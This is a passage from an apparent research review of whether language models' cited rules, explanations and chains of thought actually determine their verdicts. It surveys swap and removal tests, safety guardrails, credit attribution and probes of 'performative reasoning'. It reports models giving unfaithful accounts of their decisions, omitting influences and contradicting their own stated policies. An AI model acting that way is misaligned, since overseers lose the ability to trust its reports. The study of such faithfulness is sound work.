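A model can fall short of 100 percent because it ignores the authority or because it applies the authority badly. Suppose it considers each question separately and answers correctly with probability *a*. When the correct answers differ, its two verdicts differ if it gets both right or both wrong, which happens with probability

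$$a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

Qwen3-8B answered 76.7 percent of the ContractNLI questions correctly. At that accuracy, the formula gives 64 percent, close to the 66.7 percent of verdicts the model changed, so ordinary mistakes could explain the whole shortfall. On ECHR, its accuracy was 88.9 percent, for which the formula gives 80 percent, but the model changed only 48.1 percent of its verdicts. It seems to have often reached the same verdict there whichever article the question named. This estimate is rough because the accuracy figure comes from the main sample, and the cases where the correct answer changes with the rule may have been harder.

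To measure how often verdicts change for no good reason, the team also reworded the ECHR question without changing its meaning. The rewording changed 13.8 to 23.3 percent of verdicts in the same five models, compared with 31.0 to 58.6 percent for the swap. In each model, the rewording changed less than half as many verdicts as the swap did. The authority therefore had some effect on the verdict, but its effect was much too small in the cases where it should have been decisive.

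A second control gave less clear results. The team replaced the real authority with a placeholder with no legal standing, which changed between 10.0 and 51.7 percent of ECHR verdicts. For both Qwen models, the placeholder changed more verdicts than the unrelated article did. Nobody can violate a provision that doesn't exist, so a model that applies the question as written should switch from "violation" to "no violation". On a sample with 15 violations in 30 cases, it would change half its verdicts. The team treats such changes as a sign of general instability, but the paraphrase is a better measure of noise because it doesn't change the correct answer.

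### What else the swap changes

Replacing Article 8 with Article 3 changes the question as well as the rule. A model might answer "no violation" because it assigns a low probability to findings of torture, without comparing the article with the facts. Its verdict would then change with the article even though it had applied neither. The team acknowledges that their controls reduce this problem but don't remove it.

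The CaseHOLD test avoids the problem because the excerpt and the five options stay the same, but the name of a precedent may be redundant. If the excerpt already describes the point of law, a careful lawyer could choose the right holding without knowing the precedent's name. The low rates on CaseHOLD, from zero to 21.7 percent, are weak evidence that the models ignore precedents, because a model that relied on the description rather than the name would also have low rates.

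Changing the outcome of a precedent has a much larger effect. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a written policy, a request, such as one for a refund, and three closely similar past cases. They chose requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in some tries and denied in others. Switching the recorded decisions in those cases from denial to approval raised approval rates by about 30 to 55 percentage points in three models, with the policy and the request unchanged.

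In one example, a customer asks the game store Steam for a refund after playing a game for three hours. The policy guarantees refunds only for less than two hours of play, but it allows the store to review other requests. DeepSeek approved the refund in none of six tries when the past cases ended in denial, and in all six when they ended in approval. One approval cites both "similar past cases" and criterion 2, which covers discretionary reviews. The citation of past cases fits these results well. Criterion 2 may have been necessary for approval, but it was in the prompt under both conditions, so it can't explain why the verdict changed.

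Switching the decisions in the past cases had much less effect when those cases resembled a different request. In a separate run with DeepSeek, it moved the approval rate by 9 points instead of 43. So a precedent's effect on the verdict depends on which part of it is changed and how closely it matches the case.

The legal experiment also used too few cases to give precise estimates. With 30 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for Qwen3-14B on ECHR runs from 13.8 to 48.3 percent. For 8 changes in 12 agreements, an exact interval runs from about 35 to 90 percent. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the team found almost no statistically reliable differences between models.

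The prompt also told the models to name an authority, and for three of the datasets the question already named it. The high naming rates show that the models followed instructions and, on those three datasets, repeated the authority from the question. They don't measure how often a model cites an authority unprompted or how well it picks one. The swap test doesn't cover models such as gpt-oss, which cite policies from memory.

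### Why the models always named the rule first

The team also looked for cases in which a model settled on its verdict before naming the authority, which would suggest post-hoc rationalization. They converted the model's hidden state at the end of each sentence of reasoning into scores for the possible verdicts. They counted a model as committed from the first sentence after which the top-scoring verdict never changed. For every model and every pair of authorities, the model committed before naming the authority in zero percent of responses.

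This result is weak evidence of when the models decided. They usually named the authority in their first sentence, and the team took no readings before the end of that sentence. A model that was certain of its verdict before it started writing would therefore still appear to commit only after naming the authority. The probes that predicted refusals from the first token, or from the end of the prompt, don't have this problem.

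Even if a model named the article before it decided, naming it might not have caused the decision. The team suggests that the models open with a routine restatement of the question and then decide mostly from the facts, which would produce the same order.

The team also checked whether models mentioned the authority again after committing. On ECHR, they did so in 20 to 70 percent of responses. Llama-3.1-8B changed its verdict most often after the swap but repeated the article in only a third of responses, while Qwen3-14B changed its verdict least often and repeated the article most. How often a model mentions a rule is evidently a poor guide to how much its verdict depends on that rule.

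### When the facts give the answer away

Another experiment changed only the text of the rule and kept the question the same. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, gave five models a rule and a scenario and asked whether the scenario complied with "the stated rule". The rules came from 20 areas, including European data protection law, financial regulation and the policies of companies such as Reddit. The models answered in a word or two without reasoning first.

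The team ran up to 200 cases from each area with the original rule, then reran them with the rule deleted, replaced with one from another area, or reversed by changing "must" to "must not". In the four general-purpose models, deleting the rule changed 5.2 to 7.6 percent of verdicts, replacing it changed 7.9 to 11.8 percent, and reversing it changed 6.0 to 13.5 percent. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a specialized safety model, changed its verdict in no more than 1.5 percent of cases under any condition, but its accuracy was close to chance and the task was very different from the one it was trained for.

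The general-purpose models were right about 90 to 92 percent of the time with the rule and 87 to 92 percent without it. Most scenarios must have contained enough clues for the models to reach the right answer without the rule, perhaps by describing obviously improper conduct. A model could cite the correct rule in every case without needing it in most of them. Some of the unchanged verdicts may also have had more than one sufficient cause.

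Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 cases that it judged correctly with the rule and incorrectly without it. Replacing the rule with an unrelated one changed 73 to 78 percent of the verdicts in these cases. Sadhu and colleagues take this as evidence that models follow the rule closely when they need it. But they selected cases in which removing the rule had already changed the verdict, so a high rate was likely. A calculation that uses only how often each model gave each verdict, without matching verdicts to cases, predicts 67 to 72 percent. Only Llama-3.1-8B clearly exceeded its predicted rate.

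Another flaw is that the prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule. If the important clause came later, it was missing from the prompt, and deleting the rule would change little. Results on other datasets suggest that the low rates depend on the dataset as well as the model. Averaged over the three kinds of change, Llama-3.3-70B changed 8.1 percent of its verdicts in the main experiment and 31.8 percent on ContractNLI, where the scenario is a contract excerpt and the rule is a statement about it. Without that statement, the excerpt gives little indication of the answer.

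In one variation, the models had to copy the most relevant clause before giving a verdict. No model became significantly more accurate, and Qwen2.5-7B became 2.8 percentage points less accurate on the cases where verdicts had seemed least sensitive to the rule. The new prompt also contained the full rule, so the variation doesn't isolate the effect of citing a clause. It measured accuracy, not whether the verdict had become more dependent on the clause.

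Sadhu and colleagues changed only the rule and examined the hidden state at the last token before the verdict. They measured how far the state lay along a direction that separates compliant from non-compliant cases. Changing the rule moved this measurement by 13 to 23 percent of its average size, so the measurement seems to depend mostly on the scenario. Information about the rule could still be elsewhere in the hidden state, and the experiment can't show what would happen in a model that reasons before it answers.

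### Safety habits and supplied policies

Models may be more likely to disregard a policy in the prompt when they moderate content, because safety training has already taught them which material is usually unacceptable, and a platform's rules may differ. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *LPG* before developing their Latent Policy Guardrail system. They gave three models a list of rules and content that violated at least one of them. Then they removed only the violated rules, so that the correct verdict became "safe".

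Qwen3-4B gave the correct new verdict in 64 percent of cases, and a version that reasoned first did so in 82 percent. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to apply policies supplied in the prompt, was correct in only 36 percent. In most cases it still called the content unsafe even though the rule against it was gone.

The policy did have some effect on the models' verdicts. When Li and colleagues removed the whole list of rules, the models labeled almost everything safe. DynaGuard seems to have needed some policy in the prompt to find a violation, but not necessarily the one that applied. Shuffling the rules, which shouldn't have mattered, also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points.

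Some of the unsafe verdicts may have been correct if a remaining rule covered the same content and the dataset didn't record that. There is also reason to doubt Qwen3-4B's 64 percent, because the model may have missed some of the content it called safe after the removal even with the full policy. Its F1 score with the full policy was only 26.9 percent. F1 combines the share of violations a model finds with the share of its unsafe verdicts that are correct.

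Li and colleagues argue that models reasoning in free form tend to skim the policy and fall back on safety habits from earlier training. Their experiment supports the claim about safety habits better than the claim about reasoning, because they didn't examine what the models wrote, and the version of Qwen3-4B that reasoned first followed the change in policy more often than the version that didn't.

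Safety training can also make a model too lenient for a given policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares Llama Guard with the general-purpose Llama 4 on Bluesky posts, with Bluesky's moderation policy in both models' prompts. Llama Guard often failed to flag targeted insults and profanity as rude, even though the policy defines that category, while Llama 4 followed the definition.

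The clearest way to tell whether a model is following a rule or a habit is to give it a policy that contradicts the habit. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), one of five policies prohibits all physical intimacy, so a picture of a couple embracing counts as unsafe. Ordinary safety training wouldn't lead a model to object to this picture, so it can only label it correctly by using the policy.

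*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea in a larger test, with 265 images and 28 policies. Nearly every image is acceptable under some policies and not under others. For example, one policy allows nudity in medical or educational material and another prohibits it everywhere. For each pair of policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image, a model gets credit only if both verdicts are right.

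Six specialized safety models scored between 1.6 and 10.5 percent on the pairs. Random guessing would get both verdicts right 25 percent of the time, so these models must usually have given an image the same verdict under both policies, though part of the gap could arise because they also had to name the kind of violation. One of them, GuardReasoner-VL-3B, had an F1 score of 59.2 percent when Song and colleagues scored each verdict separately, but scored only 3.2 percent on the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8 percent on the pairs, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6. A small model that Song and colleagues trained on such pairs reached 72.1 percent, so the low scores don't reflect a general limit on what models can learn.

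General-purpose models looked much more responsive in a test of AI judges, which are models that review the actions of other AI systems. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks, changing "must not" to "should avoid", for example. The five judges changed 32 to 71 percent of their verdicts. All but one of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe, which shows that the judges were using the policy.

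The test doesn't show that the judges were using particular clauses, because the lenient wording ran through the whole policy. A judge could have picked up the general tone and raised its threshold for everything. Some judges also reacted to changes that should have made no difference. Moving the exceptions into a separate section at the front, without changing what they allowed, changed up to 9.1 percent more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt. Weng and colleagues found no such increase in the largest judge, GPT-5.6-sol.

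### Exceptions and clauses that interact

The rules in real policies usually depend on one another. For example, a rule against graphic images may have an exception for news reporting, and that exception may not apply on a service for children. A model that cites only the prohibition cites a real rule that covers the image, but it may reach the wrong verdict.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, tested whether models can handle such connections between rules. They divided the moderation policies of large platforms into 93 basic rules and labeled 92 relations between them. For instance, an exception can override a prohibition, or a rule may apply only if another condition holds. They built 2,166 cases from images and text and tested ten models on them.

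The models were better at recognizing content than at working out how the rules fit together. LLaVAGuard-7B, a specialized safety model, had the highest score for identifying which content rules applied, with an F1 of 83.7 percent. But it scored zero on recognizing when one rule overrides another rule or changes its threshold. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model of the same size, scored about 38 percent on each. The best model averaged 64.8 percent across all the relations, compared with 86.7 percent for human experts.

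Labeling relations is abstract, and a model might apply an exception correctly without being able to classify it. In another task, which is closer to making a decision, Lu and colleagues kept the policy, image and text the same and varied the intended audience or the purpose, such as medical or educational use. The best model got every version right in 35.4 percent of cases, compared with 84.2 percent for the experts. Models did considerably better on individual versions, with F1 scores of up to 67.1 percent, so many of their correct verdicts came from cases in which they got another version wrong.

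Spelling out the rules helped little with a related task, deciding whether a case contained enough information for a verdict. When Lu and colleagues added the basic rules and their relations to the prompt, the largest improvement was 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4 got 3.8 points worse. Instructions to reason through the policy first changed scores by −4.4 to +2.2 points.

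## Can a model report which rule it relied on?

Having a model report which rule it used would be faster than removing or swapping a rule for every decision, but the report can be wrong in several ways. Suppose a model reports that it refused a request because of clause 4. It may break clause 4 on the next similar request. It may also have depended on clause 7, which would make the report an omission. Or it may have refused even without clause 4, which would make the report a false attribution. Comparing a model's reports with its behavior can reveal a broken rule, but detecting an omission or a false attribution requires testing what the decision depended on.

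### Crediting a user's suggestion

Zhou and colleagues made the most direct measurements in October 2026, when they applied their removal test to eleven frontier models. They tested suggestions from users, not rules. A typical prompt contained a factual question, the suggestion "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure," and an instruction to end with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none". The 1,708 questions covered trivia and common misconceptions, and each had a correct suggestion in one run and a wrong one in another.

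When a suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the eleven models credited it in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. They rarely acknowledged it anywhere else in the response either. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, gave credit more often, but they also credited many suggestions that had made no difference. The table shows six of the models:

| Model | Credited when it mattered (%) | Credited when it didn't (%) | Balanced accuracy |
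|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71 | 65 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 23 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31 | 7 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 2 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

GPT-5.5 credited 55 percent of the influential suggestions and left 77 percent of the non-influential ones uncredited, for a balanced accuracy of 0.66. No frontier model scored higher, and giving credit at random would score 0.50.

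Even that score is less useful to a reader than it sounds, because suggestions changed GPT-5.5's answer in only 270 of roughly 3,400 cases. At the rates in the table, the model would have credited about 150 suggestions that changed its answer and about 700 that didn't. So when GPT-5.5 credited a suggestion, the suggestion had changed its answer only about one time in six.

### Training on the results of reruns

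Zhou and colleagues also trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to give credit more accurately. Their method, CREDIT, starts with a model's own response to a question. They use the removal test to check whether the supplied information influenced the answer, then rewrite only the last line of the response so that it correctly names the source or says "none". They then fine-tune the model on the corrected responses. The method needs no hand labeling because the labels come from the model's own behavior.

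Training raised balanced accuracy on held-out trivia questions from a range of 0.49 to 0.80 to a range of 0.85 to 0.90. Before training, Qwen3-8B left out every influential suggestion and falsely credited 1 percent of the others. After training, both error rates were 14 percent. When the researchers shuffled the labels among the examples, the trained model scored 0.50, so learning the format wasn't enough. Telling untrained models to name only information that had changed their answer raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 0.49 to 0.51 and lowered Qwen3-14B's.

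A very simple rule, crediting the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it, does almost as well as CREDIT on these questions. It scores 0.76 to 0.89 because a model seldom gives a particular wrong answer unless someone has suggested it. It is harder to tell which of the answers that agree with a suggestion depended on it. On that task, the three main CREDIT models scored between 0.74 and 0.82, up from between 0.49 and 0.68. This result matters most for rule citations, because a refusal nearly always agrees with the clause the model cites for it, so agreement can't be used to tell whether the clause was needed.

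Zhou and colleagues compared CREDIT with training that put the acknowledgment in the chain of thought instead. The model trained that way reached 0.74 in its reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in its final answer. After CREDIT training, Qwen3-8B sometimes drafted the crediting line while reasoning, and its final line contradicted the draft in 26 percent of those cases, up from 2 percent before training. A model's chain of thought and final answer can therefore contain different accounts of the same decision, and one may be accurate when the other isn't.

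### From suggestions to rules

The low crediting rates for user suggestions don't apply to rules, because crediting depends heavily on where the information comes from and how it is worded. Some tests put the information in the system prompt, where a company would usually put its policy. One version presented it as an answer key "for grading only", and another as a neutral note. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited user suggestions in only 8 percent of the cases in which they influenced its answer. It credited the answer key in 92 percent of such cases and in none of the others. It credited the neutral note almost every time, whether or not the note influenced its answer.

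The benefits of training may not extend to new kinds of information either. CREDIT's training data included suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from other AI systems. Training improved crediting for some kinds of information the data didn't cover, such as a user's claim to be a professor, but not reliably for system-prompt notes. On these notes, Qwen3-8B gained 0.01, Qwen3-14B lost 0.04, and a DeepSeek model gained 0.06 but still credited only 20 percent of the notes that had mattered. Zhou and colleagues didn't try adding such notes to the training data.

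A policy also has many clauses, and CREDIT was less accurate when a prompt contained even two pieces of information that pointed to different answers. When the influential piece was another AI's answer, the trained Qwen models credited it in only 8 to 9 percent of cases.

The removal test also works for clauses in a prompt, but the typical error might well be different. Models get little training to admit that a user swayed them, but methods like deliberative alignment train them to write about policies. For rules, the bigger problem may therefore be false attribution, where a model cites a rule that didn't affect its decision. The legal swap tests suggest this, since models named the authority in most responses but their verdicts often didn't follow it, although the prompt had told them to name one.

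Omissions may still be common in the part of a response that users see. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies the reasons models give when they refuse, and only 6 percent of the refusals appealed to a policy. Most used ethical language, as did 92 percent of those from Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o usually gave no reason. Some of these refusals may have depended on a policy the model didn't mention, as when gpt-oss-20b cited one in its chain of thought and then gave the user a one-line apology. Classifying refusal messages can't show how many did, because it doesn't test what caused the refusals.

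### Asking for the rule after the decision

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, the September 2026 study of Bluesky posts, includes an experiment comparing Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated. After each model chose a label, the researchers sent a second message asking for a short explanation and exact quotations from the policy.

Each model quoted only about half of the policy's 177 rules. When the two models chose the same label, they tended to quote the same rules. The correlation between how often each model quoted each rule was 0.82 in those cases and 0.58 when the labels differed. For example, on posts that Gemma labeled rude and Qwen labeled safe, Gemma more often quoted the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often quoted the exceptions to it.

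The quotations matched the labels, but there are two possible reasons. The models may have read the policy differently and labeled the posts accordingly, or they may have chosen a label and then looked for text to support it. The second message encouraged looking for support afterward, because it asked for a justification of the final decision and told the models not to describe their reasoning or the alternatives they had considered. The quotations came too late to affect the labels, though the quoted rules could have, since those were in the prompt from the start.

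The researchers also varied how much of the policy the prompt contained. On a random sample of posts, 95 to 96 percent of each model's decisions about whether to flag a post stayed the same. Human annotators judged only 2.7 percent of these posts unsafe, and most of the others would be acceptable under any version of the policy, so this result doesn't show that the policy's details hardly mattered. Only a test that removed the quoted rules could have revealed false attributions.

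Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, similarly tested explanations by supplying what a model had cited as missing. The models answered questions such as which of two films had a director who died later, choosing from a list of candidates with short profiles. They then named a candidate they had ruled out and described what its profile lacked. Rastogi added a sentence with the missing fact to that profile and asked the question again. As a control, Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

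In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters choosing among four candidates, the missing fact was more likely than an irrelevant sentence to make the model switch to the candidate it had rejected. When only one of the two sentences caused a switch, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. But the difference wasn't statistically reliable in a second group of three models, or in the first group when there were six candidates. The clearest result was that an irrelevant sentence changed more choices when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than to the profile of one the model hadn't mentioned. The model's explanation may have identified the right candidate better than the right reason.

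About 32 percent of the specific complaints were false, since the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. In a pilot with 40 questions, models gave this kind of reason 20.8 percent of the time without being asked and 72.5 percent of the time when asked, but their accuracy barely changed.

The same method would work for refusals in which the model cites a missing exception. If a model says it would have helped a medical professional, an experimenter could add that the user is a nurse and see whether the model complies. As a control, the experimenter could instead add an irrelevant detail of the same length.

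### Comparing stated policies with behavior

Instead of asking about a particular decision, Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to describe their safety policies and then checked whether they followed them. The policies covered 45 categories of harm, from hate speech to risky financial advice. For each category, a model answered five questions:

- What does it do by default?
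- When does it refuse?
- When does it comply?
- Does the wording or context of a request make a difference?
- How would it state the whole policy in one sentence?

A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.1, sorted the answers into types. An absolute rule means the model always refuses. A conditional rule has stated exceptions, such as requests for educational information. An adaptive rule has exceptions and also depends on how the user frames the request. Mittal classed answers that were too vague to test as opaque and left them out of the score.

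Mittal then gave the models prompts from three safety benchmarks in fresh conversations, without showing them the policies they had stated. There were 47,496 observations in all. The consistency score is the share of responses that matched the stated rule, averaged over the categories:

| Model | Absolute rules | Opaque answers | Overall consistency | Consistency on absolute rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
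| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 0.800 | 0.777 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 0.545 | 0.324 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 0.294 | 0.264 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.214 |

The models therefore departed from their stated policies in 20 to 76 percent of cases. DeepSeek, for example, claimed that it always refused requests for religious proselytizing. When Mittal asked it for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism, it replied "Of course" and wrote one. DeepSeek complied with all ten of the original prompts in that category. The only reasoning model, o4-mini, was the most consistent, but it gave no usable policy for 13 categories. When asked about hate speech, it answered only, "I'm sorry, but I can't share that."

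These figures are weaker evidence about the individual policies than they seem. Every mismatch came from SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that Mittal treats as clearly harmful. For those requests, the method predicts a refusal whether the stated rule is absolute, conditional or adaptive, because Mittal assumes that none of the exceptions apply. The score on these requests therefore depends on how often a model refuses, and it could stay the same even if the model's stated exceptions were quite different.

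Most of the SORRY-Bench prompts were also reworded versions of the originals, such as misspelled, dialect or translated versions. Refusal rates were 19 percentage points lower on these versions for o4-mini and 37 to 52 points lower for the other models. The scoring may explain some of that drop. A program searched each response for 48 refusal phrases and counted a substantial response with none of them as compliance. If all the phrases were English, like the examples Mittal gives, a refusal in Chinese would have counted as compliance. Mittal also counted a request as refused when the hosting company's filter blocked it before the model could respond.

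Another problem is that the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, was also one of the four models under test. A second judge, GPT-4o, gave the same classification in 156 of the 180 cases, and 18 of the 24 disagreements concerned o4-mini.

Despite these flaws, the audit can detect when a model breaks a rule it claims to follow, as the Hinduism example shows. But it can't detect when a model wrongly attributes a decision to a rule, because a refusal that matches the stated policy may still have had another cause. It also can't find rules that a model follows without stating them. For example, o4-mini may have a fairly definite policy on hate speech that it won't or can't describe, but Mittal excluded that category from the score.

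### Moral principles before and after a choice

A model can also justify a choice with a moral principle. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the car can save only one of two groups of people. They compared the reasons models gave when they reasoned step by step before choosing with the reasons they gave when they chose first and then explained.

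Another model sorted the reasons into 16 kinds. Eight were consequentialist, appealing to outcomes such as the number of lives saved, and eight were deontological, appealing to duties or rules such as treating everyone equally. Samway and colleagues subtracted the deontological share from the consequentialist share, so a score of 1 means that every reason was consequentialist and −1 means that every reason was deontological.

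Reasoning written before the choice relied more on duties than explanations written afterwards did. Its average score was 0.052, which is almost evenly balanced, compared with 0.230 for the explanations. It clearly leaned toward duties only in dilemmas about gender, where the score was −0.143.

The models' choices differed between the two conditions, as did their reasons. When one group was larger, models that reasoned first scored 0.792 on a measure of how often they saved it, compared with 0.641 for models that chose first. The two sets of reasons therefore partly explain different decisions, so the difference between them doesn't show that the models decided on the basis of duties and then cited outcomes to look sensible. Oddly, the models talked more about outcomes when they chose first, even though they saved fewer people in that condition.

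Reasons given before the choice were also more closely related to the choices. For example, the correlation between how often models mentioned the number of lives and how often they saved the larger group was stronger when the reasoning came first. Samway and colleagues cautiously suggest that such reasoning is more faithful than an explanation after the fact. However, correlations across models don't show that a principle decided any particular case, and nobody removed a principle to see whether the choice would change. The experiment shows that the order of reasoning and choosing affects which principles a model cites, but it can't identify which cited principles had no effect on the choice or which influential ones the model left out.

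In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared stated principles with choices more directly. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including whether to steal food and whether to break a promise. Judge models rated the justifications using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. At stage 4, people appeal mainly to law and social order, and at stages 5 and 6 to abstract principles such as human rights. About 86 percent of the models' responses were rated stage 5 or 6, compared with about 20 percent for people.

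Overall, the justifications matched the choices fairly well, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). But some models repeatedly gave a justification from stage 5 or 6 for a choice that fit stage 3 or 4 better, which Kasat and colleagues call moral decoupling. It was most pronounced in gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and least pronounced in the largest reasoning models.

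In principle, such a comparison can detect a model that states a principle and acts against it. But Kohlberg's stages are poorly suited to this because they classify reasons rather than actions. Someone can decide to steal the food, or not to, for reasons at almost any stage, so a mismatch in stage needn't be a contradiction. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational, so even a match doesn't show that the principle influenced the choice.

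### Explanations that help with prediction

There is also evidence that models' explanations contain information about how they decide. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most pairs, the second case was a real record that differed from the first in at most two features.

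Five other models acted as predictors. Each saw the first case and the original model's answer, and predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ are the predictors' average accuracies, the normalized gain is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, they fix 9 of the 30 errors in every 100 predictions, for a gain of 0.30. Explanations helped for every model, with actual gains from 0.11 to 0.37, and the models' chains of thought led to the same conclusion. A model's own explanation helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

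An explanation can help readers predict a model's decisions and still be wrong about their cause. Suppose a model refuses requests that contain alarming words and always cites the clause on weapons when it does. Someone who reads the citation can predict that the model will refuse similar requests, even if deleting the clause would not change its decisions. The gain in prediction accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the cited rule governed the decision.

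The method does expose some misleading explanations. For about 5 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, explaining that the numbers were equal and citing "the principle of not taking active measures". When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, so that staying on course would kill the women, it swerved.

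GPT-5.2 broke its stated principle in the second case, and the principle probably hadn't decided the first case either. Both choices spared the women, but the explanation didn't give that as a reason. A single pair of answers could therefore combine all three failures. The pattern could also be partly chance, because the researchers sampled only one answer to each version, though Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma. Running each version many times would show whether the swap reliably changes the choice.

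## When does written reasoning matter more, and when less?

Models rely on their written reasoning more in some tasks than in others. In the experiments with edited checklists and rubrics, they followed the edits less often on tasks they could do without a checklist or rubric. A common explanation is that written reasoning matters when a model can't settle a question without writing something down. If so, citing a rule should influence the decision more in a complicated case than in an obvious one.

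### Why a model might have to write

For each token it writes, a model has only a fixed number of layers to work with. Each layer can use what lower layers computed at the same position and at earlier ones, but nothing from higher layers. A result at the top of the stack can therefore get back to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token. If the model has *D* layers and writes *n* tokens of reasoning, the longest sequence of steps in which each depends on the one before is roughly

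$$\begin{cases} D & \text{without written reasoning,} \\ nD & \text{with written reasoning.} \end{cases}$$

Korbak (2025), an OpenAI researcher, says in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that people can learn from chains of thought partly because transformers (the design behind most language models) have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks.

If a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning must affect the answer. But written reasoning can also affect an answer the model could have reached without it. For instance, in one model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the opening sentence often determined whether the model refused, whereas in gpt-oss-20b the decision formed more gradually.

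### Recall questions and multi-step questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, on easier and harder questions. The easier set, MMLU-Redux, covers 57 subjects and consists mostly of questions a model can answer by recalling facts. The harder set, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 graduate-level science questions that tend to need several steps. Every question in both sets has four answer options.

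The team tracked the answer through each chain of thought in three ways. A probe predicted the final answer from the hidden states so far. It combined the hidden states of many tokens, because a probe given only one token's hidden state did little better than chance. Forced answering cut the reasoning off and made the model choose an option. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judged whether it had reached an answer.

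On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the beginning, long before Gemini could find an answer in the text. On the harder questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The team then compared how fast the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy rose over the course of the reasoning. In this table, a figure near 0 means that they rose at about the same rate:

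| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The difference between easy and hard questions is much clearer in DeepSeek-R1 than in gpt-oss-120b, whose gap on the hard questions was still about half its gap on the easy ones. The team trained the probes only on MMLU questions, which could have made them less accurate on GPQA, but forced answering needs no training and showed the same pattern.

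One recall question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90 percent confidence as soon as the prompt ended. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. On a question about Python 3, the probe at first predicted an answer that would be right for Python 2. Partway through its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 noted the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

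The comparison shows when the text reveals an answer, but not whether the text produces it. On the recall questions, forced answering is good evidence that the model could have answered without most of its reasoning. On the harder questions, the model may have used the text to work out the answer, or the text may have reported progress that the model was making anyway. Even there, some of the text was unnecessary. When the team stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 80 percent confident and took the probe's prediction as the answer, they used half as many tokens and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy.

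How easy a question is also depends on the model. In the smallest model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance on the MMLU questions and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. In the full 671-billion-parameter model, the probe was accurate almost immediately.

Boppana and colleagues also examined steps where a model backtracks, reconsiders or suddenly realizes something. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses to MMLU questions, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 percent throughout. Backtracking and similar steps made up about 2.0 percent of the steps in those responses, compared with 4.5 percent in the others. They are therefore a weak sign that the answer was less settled.

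Written reconsideration is also a poor guide to when the model's answer changes. In DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe's prediction on MMLU but not on GPQA, and in gpt-oss-120b they seemed to come before the shifts. The results also changed substantially with the window size. Ri and colleagues found that most switches between refusing and complying came after the outcome was settled, which is another reason not to take such passages at face value.

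### Errors inserted into the reasoning

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* measures the effect of written reasoning directly, by changing one step and making the model continue from there. It uses only questions that the model answered correctly in at least three steps. In mathematics problems, the change is a different number or operation. In other tasks, it might be a sentence that confidently asserts a wrong answer or rules out the right one. If the model still gets the right answer, the altered step didn't determine it.

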